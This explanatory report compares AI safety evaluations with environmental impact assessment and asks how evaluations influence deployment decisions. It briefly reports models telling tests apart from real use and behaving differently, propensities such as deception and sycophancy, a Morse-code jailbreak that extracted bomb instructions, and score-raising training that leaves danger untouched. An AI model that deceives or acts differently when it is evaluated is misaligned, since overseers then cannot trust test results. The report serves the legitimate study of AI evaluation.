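# Do Safety and Impact Evaluations Change Deployment Decisions, and How Can Their Influence Be Measured?

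## Evaluations, impact assessments and the decisions they are meant to inform

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. An impact assessment is a structured prediction of the effects of a project or system, made before an authority approves it. The best-known kind, environmental impact assessment (EIA), covers developments such as roads, mines and pipelines, and most countries require it by law.

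Safety evaluations and impact assessments are meant to inform decisions, but even a well-conducted one may not change the decision. A company can test a model thoroughly and then release exactly what it would have released anyway. Influence here means the difference between the decision people make with the evaluation and the one they would have made without it. This is hard to measure because only one of those decisions ever happens. Researchers have worked on the problem for decades in environmental impact assessment (EIA) but for only a few years in AI, so EIA research offers the AI field both evidence and some warnings.

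### Safety evaluations of AI models

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes how a directed test proceeds. The evaluators pick a risk, turn it into something they can observe and count, and measure it. Then someone judges the result against a standard such as "safe enough". Because that last step is a value judgement, two managers can accept the same score, even from a perfect test, and disagree about whether to release the model.

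Capability tests measure what a model can do, for example whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Behaviour tests measure how a model tends to act. Specialists call these tendencies "propensities", and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and bias as examples. Safeguard tests measure how well a developer's protections hold, for example whether a tester can extract instructions for making a pathogen by wording the request cleverly (a jailbreak).

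Developers need both capability and behaviour tests because a dangerous ability only makes harm possible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, points out that the likelihood of harm depends partly on the system's tendency to use the ability.

The order of the tests also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, usually test for maximum capability after training a model to follow instructions and before adding safeguards. Testers may retrain the model further or connect it to other software to find the upper limit of what someone could do by misusing it. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards are needed. They test those safeguards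 once they are in place, and again whenever they change the model, add a tool or build the model into a larger product. According to the Forum, these later tests are the ones meant to guide deployment decisions.

The Forum also describes uplift studies, which measure how well people perform tasks with a model's help. In its biology example, one group has access to an AI model and a control group has only web search. Both attempt steps in a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' success rates indicates how much risk the model adds beyond what people could already do with web search.

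These tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and current tests cannot rule out any given harmful capability. The 2025 edition describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Decision-makers therefore need not conclude from clean results that release is safe, and companies still weigh alarming results against their other goals.

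### From test result to deployment decision

A deployment decision settles whether and on what terms to put an AI system into use, either publicly (a release decision) or inside the company (internal deployment). On paper, evaluation results reach the decision-makers by a fairly standard route. Many large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links evaluation results to safeguards and deployment decisions. It usually names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that these frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation before the developer applies safeguards. The next step, once safeguards are in place, is an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system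 is acceptably safe for a particular use. Some developers have internal panels that consider this material. Developers then commonly publish test results in a system card, a report on the model's evaluations and safeguards that usually appears at release.

An evaluation's result can also determine who makes the decision. Under NVIDIA's framework, engineering teams document the evaluation of a low-risk model themselves. Approval must come from the head of the business unit at the fourth of five risk levels, and from an independent committee at the fifth.

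Possible decisions range from ordinary release to abandonment. The examples below come from frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated in February 2026. Developers revise these frameworks often, so the table shows the range of options but may not match every current rule.

| Decision | What the developer does | A rule that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Puts the model on general offer | Naver: deploy a low-risk system, then monitor it |
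| Release with added safeguards | Puts it on general offer with filters, monitoring or tighter security | Amazon: no public deployment above a capability threshold without suitable risk mitigation |
| Limited release | Offers it only to chosen users | Naver: where testing has identified a risk, open the system only to authorised users |
| Delay | Holds it back until some condition holds | Naver: for other uses, withhold it until further safety measures are in place |
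| Cancellation | Gives up the release or the model | Meta: stop development at critical risk |
| Internal use only | Keeps it for the company's own staff | Meta: no release at high risk, which leaves in-house use possible |

The types of deployment decision overlap, since an indefinite delay amounts to a cancellation and a limited release often precedes a general one. The same decision can also have different causes. A company may hold a model back because a test result alarmed it or because it is short of computing power, and outsiders see the same thing in both cases.

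*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three ways evaluations can fail to guide decisions: the tests miss a capability, people misunderstand the results, or they understand accurate results but let other priorities override them. Better tests would fix only the first. Even a sound result can become outdated, because a model tested under restricted access may carry different risks once the developer connects it to stronger tools or offers it to other users.

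### Environmental impact assessment

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. American lawyers have long called NEPA environmental law's Magna Carta, as in the title of the *Texas Law Review* article *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*. EIA spread quickly to other countries. In *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)*, Retief, Bond and colleagues (2026) count over 190 countries with some form of EIA legislation.

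One clause of the Act does most of the work. The U.S. Congress, in the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (as amended to 2025), requires federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" whenever they propose a major action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must cover:

- the foreseeable effects of the action, and the harmful ones that the agency cannot avoid;
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing;
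- the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any resources that the action would commit irreversibly.

This document is called the environmental impact statement (EIS). Congress has since capped it at 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex proposals, and normally gives agencies two years to finish it.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Voluntary guidelines on biodiversity-inclusive impact assessment* set out the usual steps. In screening, officials decide whether a project needs a full assessment, a limited one or none. In scoping, they decide which effects and alternatives the study will examine, and write its terms of reference. Specialists then predict the effects and report them in an environmental impact statement (EIS), which the authorities and the public review against the terms of reference. In the consent decision, an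 authority approves the project, refuses it or attaches conditions. Monitoring should follow, to check whether the predictions were right and the developer kept its promises. National systems differ in the details. EU law, for instance, does not make scoping mandatory, according to eia.nl's *ESIA profile* of the EU. A flow chart from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) also includes an outcome in which the developer redesigns the project and resubmits it.

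One case shows how the American version works. In the early 1980s the U.S. Forest Service studied whether to permit a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State, and circulated a draft EIS for comment. The state's Department of Game replied that the valley's herd of mule deer, the largest migratory herd in the state, could shrink by more than half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 percent. The final EIS reported both views and listed measures that might soften the harm, many of them for local government to take. It recommended the second-largest version under study, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time. In July 1984 the regional forester decided to issue the permit and told staff to identify and carry out mitigation.

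Four organisations opposed to the resort sued, and an appeals court agreed that NEPA required the agency to work out mitigation measures before granting the permit. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), holding that NEPA prescribes a process and does not mandate particular results. An agency that has adequately identified and evaluated the environmental costs may still decide that other values outweigh them. The Court nonetheless thought the required procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". It reasoned that the agency must look at the consequences before it commits resources and that publication exposes it to criticism, but it cited no measurements of this effect.

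In May 2025, the Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a federal transport board's review. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion (reproduced in Reason, 2025) calls the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Agencies may weigh environmental consequences as they reasonably see fit, subject to other applicable laws. Judges give them "substantial deference" on the scope and content of an EIS, a standard that Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) treats as possibly new. Most EIA systems elsewhere are also procedural, in that the authority must consider the effects but the assessment does not dictate its decision.

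Unlike EIA, many AI safety frameworks state in advance what the developer will do if a result crosses a threshold. In that respect they go further than NEPA, although the developer sets the commitments that constrain its own conduct.

### Procedural and substantive effectiveness

Because EIA law is about procedure, effectiveness can mean two things. An assessment is procedurally effective if people carried it out as the rules require, and substantively effective if it achieved its purpose. In *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) call substantive effectiveness the ultimate test and observe that researchers had overwhelmingly studied procedural effectiveness.

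They attribute this partly to EIA's origins as a political response to public concern about development, with practice running ahead of theory. Researchers had little to test because no one had worked out how an assessment would alter a decision. Many writers assumed that giving officials accurate predictions would lead to better decisions. Judges then interpreted NEPA as procedural, which created a practical reason to study compliance.

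The other obstacle is disagreement about what an EIA is for. Some writers think it succeeds if it informs the official, whatever the official then does. Others want it to influence the outcome, or to move a whole economy toward sustainable development. Cashmore and colleagues suggest that a local resident might count an abandoned project as a success, while the developer judges the EIA by time, cost and planning consent. A researcher can check whether a report contains a chapter on alternatives without choosing among these purposes, but has to choose one before judging whether the report worked.

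The distinction applies to AI with little change. The procedural question is whether a developer ran the tests its framework promised, on schedule, and published the results. Outsiders can partly check this from documents. The substantive question is whether the results led the developer to deploy more safely, which a complete system card is not enough to establish. Influence on a decision falls between the two. An evaluation can change a decision for the worse if a falsely reassuring result speeds up a release, and an evaluation that correctly finds nothing wrong may give no reason to change anything.

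### Limits of the comparison

Two differences limit what can be learned about AI from EIA research. One is who decides whether a project goes ahead. The *environmental impact assessment* entry on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties, follows Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration in describing EIA as an instrument for activities "subject to a decision" of a competent national authority. A mining company does not normally grant its own permit, but an AI developer mostly does the equivalent, because it builds the model, tests it or hires the testers, judges the results and decides whether to release it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that there was no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

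The contrast is only partial, because American agencies assess their own proposals as well as other people's, and NEPA now lets a project's sponsor draft the EIS under the agency's supervision. The agency must still evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for its contents. A finding that planning officials give weight to an EIS is therefore weak evidence of how a company treats bad news about its own product when competitors are close behind.

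The two fields also differ in how many assessments they produce. EU member states reported an average of about 246 EIAs each for 2022, according to the European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024) on the Union's EIA law. The number varies widely between countries, with Austria reporting 13 for 2021 and Greece averaging 1,317 a year. The data are incomplete, since only 12 of Italy's 21 regions and 10 of Spain's 17 autonomous communities replied. But Greece, Poland and France alone account for some 3,400 assessments a year. For AI, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. If each released five major models a year, the total would be 60 models.

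A researcher with thousands of assessments can draw a sample, compare similar projects and let chance differences average out. This is much harder with sixty releases from a dozen companies whose tests and thresholds differ and change from year to year. Much of the evidence on AI therefore has to come from individual decisions, and the developers hold most of the records.

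## When an evaluation can change a decision: the theory

Influence is counterfactual because it depends on what the same company would have done with the same model, in the same month, without the test. Nobody can observe what would have happened. In *Evaluation for Decisions* (1987), an address to fellow evaluators of public programmes, Carol Weiss complained that things usually went on "much as they would have gone if the evaluation had never been done". She may have been right, but she had no way to observe this directly.

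Researchers have to estimate what the decision would have been without the evaluation. They can ask the people involved, compare similar cases or reconstruct how the decision was made. Cashmore and colleagues report a British study of 40 consent decisions in which planning officers thought that only one would have gone the other way without an environmental impact assessment. Cashmore and colleagues also hold that "there can be no objective quantification of influence", which is true of a single decision. Across many decisions, researchers can estimate the average effect of evaluations by assigning them at random, but they still can't tell which particular decisions the evaluations changed.

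Whether an evaluation made a difference also depends on the alternative it is compared with, so a claim that it made none should specify that alternative. Suppose a company tests a model, finds nothing alarming and releases it. Without the test, the company would probably have released the same model, so by that comparison the test had no influence. But if the company had known from the start of development that no one would ever test the model, it might have trained it on more dangerous data or skipped some safeguards, and so released a different model.

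### A worked example

Decision theorists define a test's value of information as the amount by which the test lowers the decision-maker's expected loss. The numbers in this example are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

A developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100, releasing a safe one causes no loss, and holding the model back causes a loss of 20 whether or not it is safe. Without a test, the developer releases the model, because the expected loss from release is 10 (10 percent of 100) and the loss from holding it back is 20.

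Now the developer buys a test that flags 80 percent of unsafe models and, by mistake, 10 percent of safe ones. Over 1,000 such models the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are unsafe, so a flag raises the probability that a model is unsafe from 10 to 47 percent. Releasing a flagged model has an expected loss of 47, compared with 20 for holding it back, so the developer holds it back instead of releasing it. Of the 830 models without a flag, 20 are unsafe, or 2.4 percent, and the developer releases them. The expected loss with the test is 0.17 × 20 for the flagged models plus 0.83 × 2.4 for the rest, or about 5.4. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 4.6, compared with 8 for a perfect test.

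If the loss from holding back rises to 50, perhaps because a competitor is about to launch, the test has no value for the decision. It is as accurate as before, and a flag still means a 47 percent chance of danger. But the expected loss from releasing a flagged model is 47, which is less than the 50 from holding it back, so the developer releases the model whatever the result.

| Cost of holding back | Choice without the test | Choice after a flag | Choice with no flag | Value of the test |
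|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | 0 |
| 5 | Hold back | Hold back | Release | 2.15 |
| 20 | Release | Hold back | Release | 4.6 |
| 50 | Release | Release | Release | 0 |

At a cost of 5, a cautious developer would have held the model back without a test, so a test that clears the model changes the decision. Evaluations can therefore lead developers to release a model as well as to withhold it.

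Besides competition, strong confidence in a model's safety or harm that falls on outsiders can make a test irrelevant. Suppose the cost of holding back is 20 again, but the executives start out 99 percent sure that the model is safe. A flag then raises the chance of danger to only 7.5 percent, so they release it. Or suppose the executives have their original estimate of the risk, and an unsafe release does 100 in damage, but only 40 of it falls on the company. The company's own expected loss after a flag is about 19, just under the cost of waiting, so it releases the model. A government that counted the full damage would have held the model back on the same evidence.

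A more accurate test can sometimes restore the evaluation's influence on the decision. If the cost of holding back is 50 and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models instead of 10 percent, a flagged model has a 64 percent chance of being dangerous, and the developer would hold it back.

The 80 percent is the least certain number in the example, because no one can count the dangers that a test misses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a case from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a certain class of software flaws. When another team connected the same model to better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. If the test in the example really caught 40 percent of unsafe models instead of 80, a clean result would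 leave a 6.9 percent chance of danger, almost three times the developer's estimate. The test would still be worth having, but its value would fall from 4.6 to 1.4.

### Rational and political models

The example has a single decision-maker who knows the costs, waits for the result and then chooses. It is a simple case of the rational model, which the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) divides into five steps. The decision-maker defines the problem and the goals, lists the options, predicts the consequences of each, compares them with the goals, and picks the option that fits best. An evaluation supplies the predictions. If decisions work this way, better information yields better decisions, and the way to make evaluations more influential is to make them more accurate.

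Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment: Challenges and Opportunities*, write that this view is common among engineers and scientists who carry out EIAs, but unrealistic. In their account, agency and corporate power, interest groups and rivalries between organisations often determine what happens to a large project. This is the political model, in which decisions result from bargaining among people who want different things, and who use information as one of their bargaining tools.

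The Linha Vermelha, a highway between Rio de Janeiro's airport and city centre, illustrates the difference. The state's environmental agency exempted it from EIA under heavy political pressure, which came partly from a wish to finish the road in time for the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development. A more accurate assessment would not have helped, because officials had decided not to require one.

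An evaluation's influence also depends on when it happens. Weiss observed that many decisions happen without anyone formally making them. People in different offices take small steps that close off options, and the result looks like a choice only in retrospect. Ortolano and Shepherd describe something similar in EIA. Developers don't want to pay to assess a project that may never go ahead, so they wait until funding and approval are likely. By then they are attached to the plan. In the worked example, this would mean that the loss from holding back had risen from 20 towards 50 before the test took place.

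The arithmetic still applies under the political model, but different people put different numbers into it. A head of sales may put the loss from delay at 50 and a head of safety may put it at 20. The same flag then changes one person's mind and not the other's, and the outcome depends on which of them has the authority to decide. The rational model predicts that decisions will respond to the quality of the evidence, while the political model predicts that they will respond to who receives it, when, and what those people can do about it. Ortolano and Shepherd lean towards the political model. They report that where developers did build EIA into their planning, a "control mechanism" was at work, such as the power of an environmental agency, or of citizens through the courts, to block a project with an inadequate EIA.

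Research on public policy mostly supports the political model, although the National Research Council allows for exceptions, such as the formula that turns census counts into seats in Congress. It is less clear how far this finding applies to AI companies. Weiss's 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions that must all hold before a commissioned study directly changes a decision. They include a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and a question that information can help to settle. The findings must also be clear, arrive while the decision is still open, and not conflict with strong political interests. An AI release meets the first three conditions better than most public policy does, because there is a definite product, someone who must approve it, and a test designed for the purpose. The other three are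 doubtful, because test results are often ambiguous, they may come days before a launch, and a great deal of money may depend on going ahead.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

A study can also matter without settling a particular decision. Writers on the subject usually distinguish between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of research. Weiss did much to establish this scheme, although Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, credit Robert Rich with the terms for the first two and Karin Knorr with the term for the third.

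In instrumental use, people act on a finding. For example, a developer learns from a test that its model explains how to culture a dangerous virus, and adds a filter before release.

In conceptual use, a finding changes how people think about a problem without leading to a specific action. Engineers who see a model detect that it is being tested may put less trust in later tests that find no problems, even if they release that model unchanged. Weiss called the broader process "enlightenment" and thought it common. In the research she reviewed, a single study rarely changed the programme it examined, but officials firmly believed that ideas from research influenced them.

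Symbolic use takes two forms in Knorr's account. An official may announce an evaluation to show that something is happening while putting off any real action. More often, people cite data to support a decision they made on other grounds. For example, a company might approve a launch in March, receive its test results in April, and then publish them as evidence that it was careful.

These uses overlap. Alkin and King quote an example from the researcher Pelz. If evidence persuades someone to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If the person has already chosen B and the evidence strengthens their belief in it, the use is conceptual. If they then show the evidence to a legislative committee to justify B, the use is symbolic.

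Only instrumental use changes the decision at hand. Conceptual use may change later decisions, so it is easy to miss in a study of a single release. Symbolic use changes nothing directly, but the National Research Council sees some benefit in it because opponents find it harder to ignore an argument based on evidence and may respond with evidence of their own.

A system card looks much the same to outsiders whether the developer acted on the results or only published them. Insiders may not know whether the results affected the decision either. The Council doubts that people can make sharp distinctions when they explain how they used research, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies only on asking them.

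According to the Council, Weiss's later list adds imposed use, in which a rule obliges people to apply research. A developer's safety framework is meant to do the same. Governments have used such rules sparingly. The Council cites an estimate that programmes whose funding depended on evidence made up less than 0.2 percent of American nonmilitary discretionary spending in 2011.

### Indirect routes

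Anticipatory influence occurs when people expect an evaluation and so make changes beforehand or decide not to propose something. Ortolano and Shepherd suggest that an EIA requirement may discourage a developer from proposing a damaging project for fear that it would not pass the review. A project that is never proposed leaves no record. Cashmore and colleagues found some evidence that effective EIA systems deter unsound proposals in this way, but considered the effect extremely difficult to quantify.

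In the United States, federal agencies have reason to avoid writing a full environmental impact statement (EIS). Karkkainen, in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, argues that agencies guard against lawsuits by making these documents long, expensive and uninformative. Most federal actions get a shorter review or none. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) draws on Karkkainen's work to explain that agencies therefore have a strong incentive to design projects that need no full EIS, often by adding measures that reduce the harm. The environment then benefits without a full EIS. But an agency may also avoid useful work that would trigger a full review, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk.

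An AI developer that expects a test might respond in equally mixed ways. It could make the model safer by removing hazardous biology papers from the training data, or it could train the model on questions that resemble the test, which would improve the score without reducing the danger.

Evaluation requirements can also change who works in an organisation, because an agency that must write impact statements has to hire people who can write them. Serge Taylor described this in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other waterworks. Legal Planet gives the example of a dam-building agency full of civil engineers. Once the law requires it to predict effects on fish, it needs fisheries scientists, who tend to value fish and bring that outlook into meetings that only engineers used to attend.

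Ortolano and Shepherd, drawing on Taylor and on earlier work, report that during the 1970s the Corps created environmental units in more than 35 district and division offices and hired several hundred specialists. Their main task was to produce impact statements, but some learned how to influence the engineers who designed the projects, and used internal politics to stop or modify bad proposals. The Corps also rewrote its planning procedures to give environmental quality more weight. On this account, the work of preparing an EIS could change a project before anyone outside the Corps read the document, and even if no decision-maker ever read it, because the specialists hired to write it could influence the project's design.

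Besides NEPA, the Corps faced pressure from public opposition to its projects. Public opposition helped change Hydro-Québec, the Canadian power company. In the late 1970s its environmental unit mostly added impact statements to projects that others had already planned. By the early 1990s, after fierce resistance to its dams in the 1980s, the company had a vice presidency for the environment and ran its assessments alongside the rest of its planning. New staff may achieve little where outside pressure is missing. In Kenya, development ministries were so hostile that the environmental unit could promote EIA only for private industrial projects with no connection to the ministries. AI companies now employ biologists and security experts to test their models, and Taylor's mechanism could operate there too. But safety testers may have no threat to point to like the one at the Corps, where an environmental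 specialist could warn colleagues that a careless plan would end in court.

The remaining way an evaluation can change a decision is through outsiders. An agency must disclose harms in an environmental impact statement (EIS), and opponents can use the disclosure in lawsuits, hearings and the press. Weiss found that legislators were often more receptive to evidence from an interest group than from a supposedly neutral researcher, because they understood what the group wanted and expected the other side to point out its errors. Press coverage also adds pressure, because an official who reads about an evaluation in the newspaper knows that everyone else involved has seen the coverage too.

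A proposed dam on the Liwu River in Taiwan shows that an assessment can have effects its sponsors did not intend. The first environmental impact assessment (EIA) used a numerical rating system to value the loss of a treasured landscape. Opponents ridiculed the attempt, and public criticism was intense. After a second, independent EIA and a review of the economics, the authorities halted the project and made the area a national park. The flawed first EIA may have contributed to this outcome by giving opponents something to attack.

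This route depends on outsiders being able to see the results and act on them. Barnett and Thiergart expect AI evaluations to serve as shared reference points in debates about regulation, and alarming results to build support for stricter rules. A developer can prevent this by keeping such results private.

### A record with no blocked releases

Suppose a developer has tested ten models over several years and released all ten. We cannot tell from this record alone whether the tests were for show, as a critic may conclude, or the models were safe, as the developer may answer.

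The worked example, in which 17 percent of models receive a flag, shows how weak the evidence is. If the developer held back every flagged model, the chance of ten models in a row passing would still be 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 16 percent. If executives ignored every flag, the same record would be certain. The record therefore counts somewhat in the critic's favour, by a factor of about six.

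Anticipatory influence removes most of that advantage. A serious developer would run similar tests during development and keep fixing the model until it passed, so final tests would almost never produce a flag. Its record would then be as clean as that of the developer who ignores the results. EIA has the same ambiguity. Six of the 14 jurisdictions in a 1996 survey that Cashmore and colleagues tabulate reported no rejected projects, which could mean that officials approve everything or that developers improve or drop their worst ideas before applying.

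A test too weak to flag anything would also result in no blocked releases. A long list of blocked releases would not prove that a regime works well, since 90 of every 170 flagged models in the example are safe. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at what happened before the final decision: whether engineers changed the model after early results, whether launch dates moved, and whether anyone with authority saw a warning and overrode it.

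### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for testing explanations of a single decision. The researcher sets out rival explanations, works out what each implies about who knew what, when they knew it and what they did next, and checks those implications against documents and interviews.

A company might postpone a launch in the same month that a biology test gives an alarming result. The test may have caused the delay, or the company may have been short of computing power and would have waited anyway.

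An explanation must pass some tests to remain plausible. Political scientists call these hoop tests. If the biology result caused the delay, the people who ordered the delay must have known the result beforehand. If records show they learned of it a week later, the explanation fails. If they did know beforehand, the explanation survives, but this proves little, because executives who delayed for lack of computing power could have read the same report.

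Other evidence is likely under only one explanation, and looking for it is called a smoking-gun test. An internal message that reads "we have the capacity to launch on Tuesday, but the biology result rules it out" would be hard to account for if computing power had been the reason. Finding such a message strongly supports the explanation that the evaluation changed the decision. Failing to find one weakens that explanation only slightly, since people often make decisions in conversation and write nothing down.

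Invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and the chance that the executives knew of the result in time is 98 percent if it caused the delay and 60 percent if it did not. Learning that they knew raises the probability that the result caused the delay only from 50 to 62 percent. Learning that they did not know would have cut it to about 5 percent. Now suppose that a message like the one above would turn up 30 percent of the time if the result caused the delay and 2 percent of the time otherwise. Finding one raises the probability from 62 to 96 percent, while searching without finding one lowers it only to 54 percent.

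A document is weaker evidence that an evaluation changed a decision if it could also have been written when the decision had another cause. A press release that credits the safety team is weak evidence, because a company embarrassed by a chip shortage would have good reason to publish the same thing. A private message from before the decision is much stronger evidence. Symbolic use, in which people cite an evaluation to justify a choice they have already made, is a persistent problem because it leaves documents that look like evidence of influence.

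The rival explanations may also both be true. In the worked example, a developer releases a flagged model when the cost of delay is 50. If a shortage of computing power means that a prompt launch would go badly anyway, that cost might fall to 20, which is low enough for the flag to stop the release. Neither the flag nor the shortage would have stopped it alone, so the test did influence the decision, but only because the shortage had lowered the cost of delay.

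## What practitioners say about environmental impact assessment

Researchers who want to know whether EIA changes decisions have usually asked the people involved. Cashmore and colleagues tabulate 12 such studies, at least ten of which drew on questionnaires or interviews with planning officers, developers, consultants and others who work on assessments. These answers are self-reports, meaning participants' own statements of how much an evaluation mattered. They take less work to collect than the evidence for process tracing, and they can cover things that nobody wrote down. They are also fairly consistent, and most people who work with EIA say that it has a moderate influence on decisions.

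### How much influence people report

In October 1994, the International Association for Impact Assessment sent its members a questionnaire that took over 40 minutes to complete. Practitioner networks in Europe, Australia and New Zealand also distributed it. *Environmental Assessment in a Changing World* (Sadler, 1996) reports 324 replies, 170 of them from association members. Of the respondents, 69 percent called environmental impact assessment very or moderately influential, 25 percent marginally influential and 2 percent not influential at all.

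Cashmore and colleagues cite the 69 percent as a judgement about decisions in general, but the question was only about how much assessment usually influences decision-making by "ensuring environmental considerations are fully taken into account". An official can take a consideration fully into account and still approve the project unchanged. The same questionnaire covered other kinds of influence, and the answers varied a good deal.

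| Kind of influence | Very or moderately influential |
|---|---|
| Setting the terms and conditions of approval | 72% |
| Ensuring that decision-makers fully consider the environment | 69% |
| Redesign of the proposal | 56% |
| Siting of the proposal | 48% |
| Ensuring that decision-makers fully consider social factors | 40% |
| Ensuring arrangements to monitor effects | 38% |

According to these answers, an EIA is more likely to affect the terms of a project's approval than its location. Cashmore and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from studies of project design, in which most changes were "fine tuning".

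British planning officers gave comparable answers. In a 2002 survey by Gwilliam, one of Cashmore's co-authors, 58 officers in England and Wales rated EIA's influence on consent decisions. Twenty-eight percent said it had a large influence, 46 percent a medium one, 24 percent a small one and 2 percent none. Asked how much influence EIA should have, 67 percent chose "large".

Researchers still use surveys to study the effects of environmental impact assessment (EIA). *25 years of the UK EIA System* reports a 2011 survey in which 42 percent of 181 respondents thought EIA mainly led to limited changes in projects, 13 percent thought it led to extensive changes, and about 2 percent saw no effect. Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders*, took much the same approach as earlier surveys in the Netherlands, the UK and Denmark, and found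 that project EIA was about as effective in Flanders as in those countries. Respondents in all four places thought EIA was effective mainly because the law requires it.

Nakwaya-Jacobus, Hipondoka and colleagues collected 110 questionnaires and interviewed 25 experts for their study of Namibia, *Substantive, Normative and Transactive Effectiveness of EIA*. Forty-four percent of survey respondents rated EIA moderately effective at ensuring that officials consider an assessment's findings before deciding, and 23 percent rated it marginally effective.

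Practitioners' answers have hardly changed in about 25 years, in countries with very different governments. This agreement may mean that EIA has a moderate influence almost everywhere, or it may come from a fault in the method, since the surveys put similar questions to similar kinds of people.

### Influence on a recommendation and a different outcome

The wording of the question can change the result. *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (Wood and Jones, 1997) examined 40 British consent decisions through documents and interviews with participants. Cashmore and colleagues report that 35 percent of planning officers said they had given EIA findings substantial or considerable weight in drawing up their recommendations, 26 percent some or moderate weight, 29 percent marginal weight and 5 percent none, while 5 percent made no comment. They also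 report that 37 percent said environmental issues had been the overriding consideration.

Only one officer (3 percent) believed the decision would have gone the other way without an EIA. Another 47 percent thought the EIA had made no difference at all to the decision. The remaining 50 percent thought the decision would have been the same but that the EIA had brought other benefits, such as extra information to consider or material for setting conditions.

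Since 90 percent of officers reported at least marginal influence and 47 percent saw no difference to the decision, more than a third must have given both answers. These answers are consistent because one question was about how much weight the evidence carried and the other was about whether the outcome depended on it. Suppose a developer proposes a warehouse on derelict land, and the EIS predicts little extra noise. The planning officer relies heavily on the EIS when recommending approval. But the land was already zoned for industry and nobody objected, so the authority would have approved the warehouse anyway.

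The question about reversal also does not cover changes to the terms of an approval, such as a ban on lorries at night, which may matter a great deal to the neighbours. Some of the officers who saw other benefits presumably had such conditions in mind, while others meant only that they had more information. The officers' answers therefore put the share of decisions that EIA changed, in outcome or in terms, somewhere between 3 and 53 percent.

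Wood and Jones could compare what officers said with what they had written. According to Cashmore and colleagues, where officers claimed that EIA had more than a marginal influence, the summary reports on the proposals did not reflect it. This omission is stronger evidence than a missing document often is, because a reader would expect a report on a proposal to include the evidence that mattered most. The officers may have overstated the EIA's influence, or they may have used its findings without citing it. Wood and Jones concluded that EIA had "a gradual rather than a revolutionary effect".

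The figures can also vary widely within one survey, depending on what counts as impact. The Dutch researchers Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997) gathered more than 600 telephone responses about 100 projects and found that EIA had a clear impact in 79 percent of cases. They counted a project if EIA had changed either what people did or how they saw the project. *Doorwerking m.e.r* (Olde Wolbers, Oostdijk and colleagues, 2012), a later Dutch study of EIA's influence, breaks down the result. EIA changed the developer's proposal in 31 projects and the authority's decision in 40, for a total of 52 projects because some fall into both groups. In the other 27, EIA gave people a better picture of the alternatives or the environmental effects, but they reported no change in the proposal or the decision.

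Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta also asked whether the benefits to decision-making had justified the time and money. Respondents saw a large or reasonable net benefit in 40 percent of cases, a small one in 30 percent and none in 30 percent. A supporter of EIA could accurately quote the survey's 79 percent figure, and a sceptic its 40 percent figure.

### Documents compared with recollection

In 1994, two Dutch ministries published a review of ten EIAs that compared participants' own accounts with other evidence on the same cases. The review included interviews with the developers and the authorities. It judged the effectiveness of each EIA from the project documents, from the documents plus a reconstruction of the case, and from the participants' own interpretation. Cashmore and colleagues give the results as percentages, but numbers of cases are easier to read.

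| Basis for the judgement | Effective | Ineffective | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project documents | 2 | 5 | 3 |
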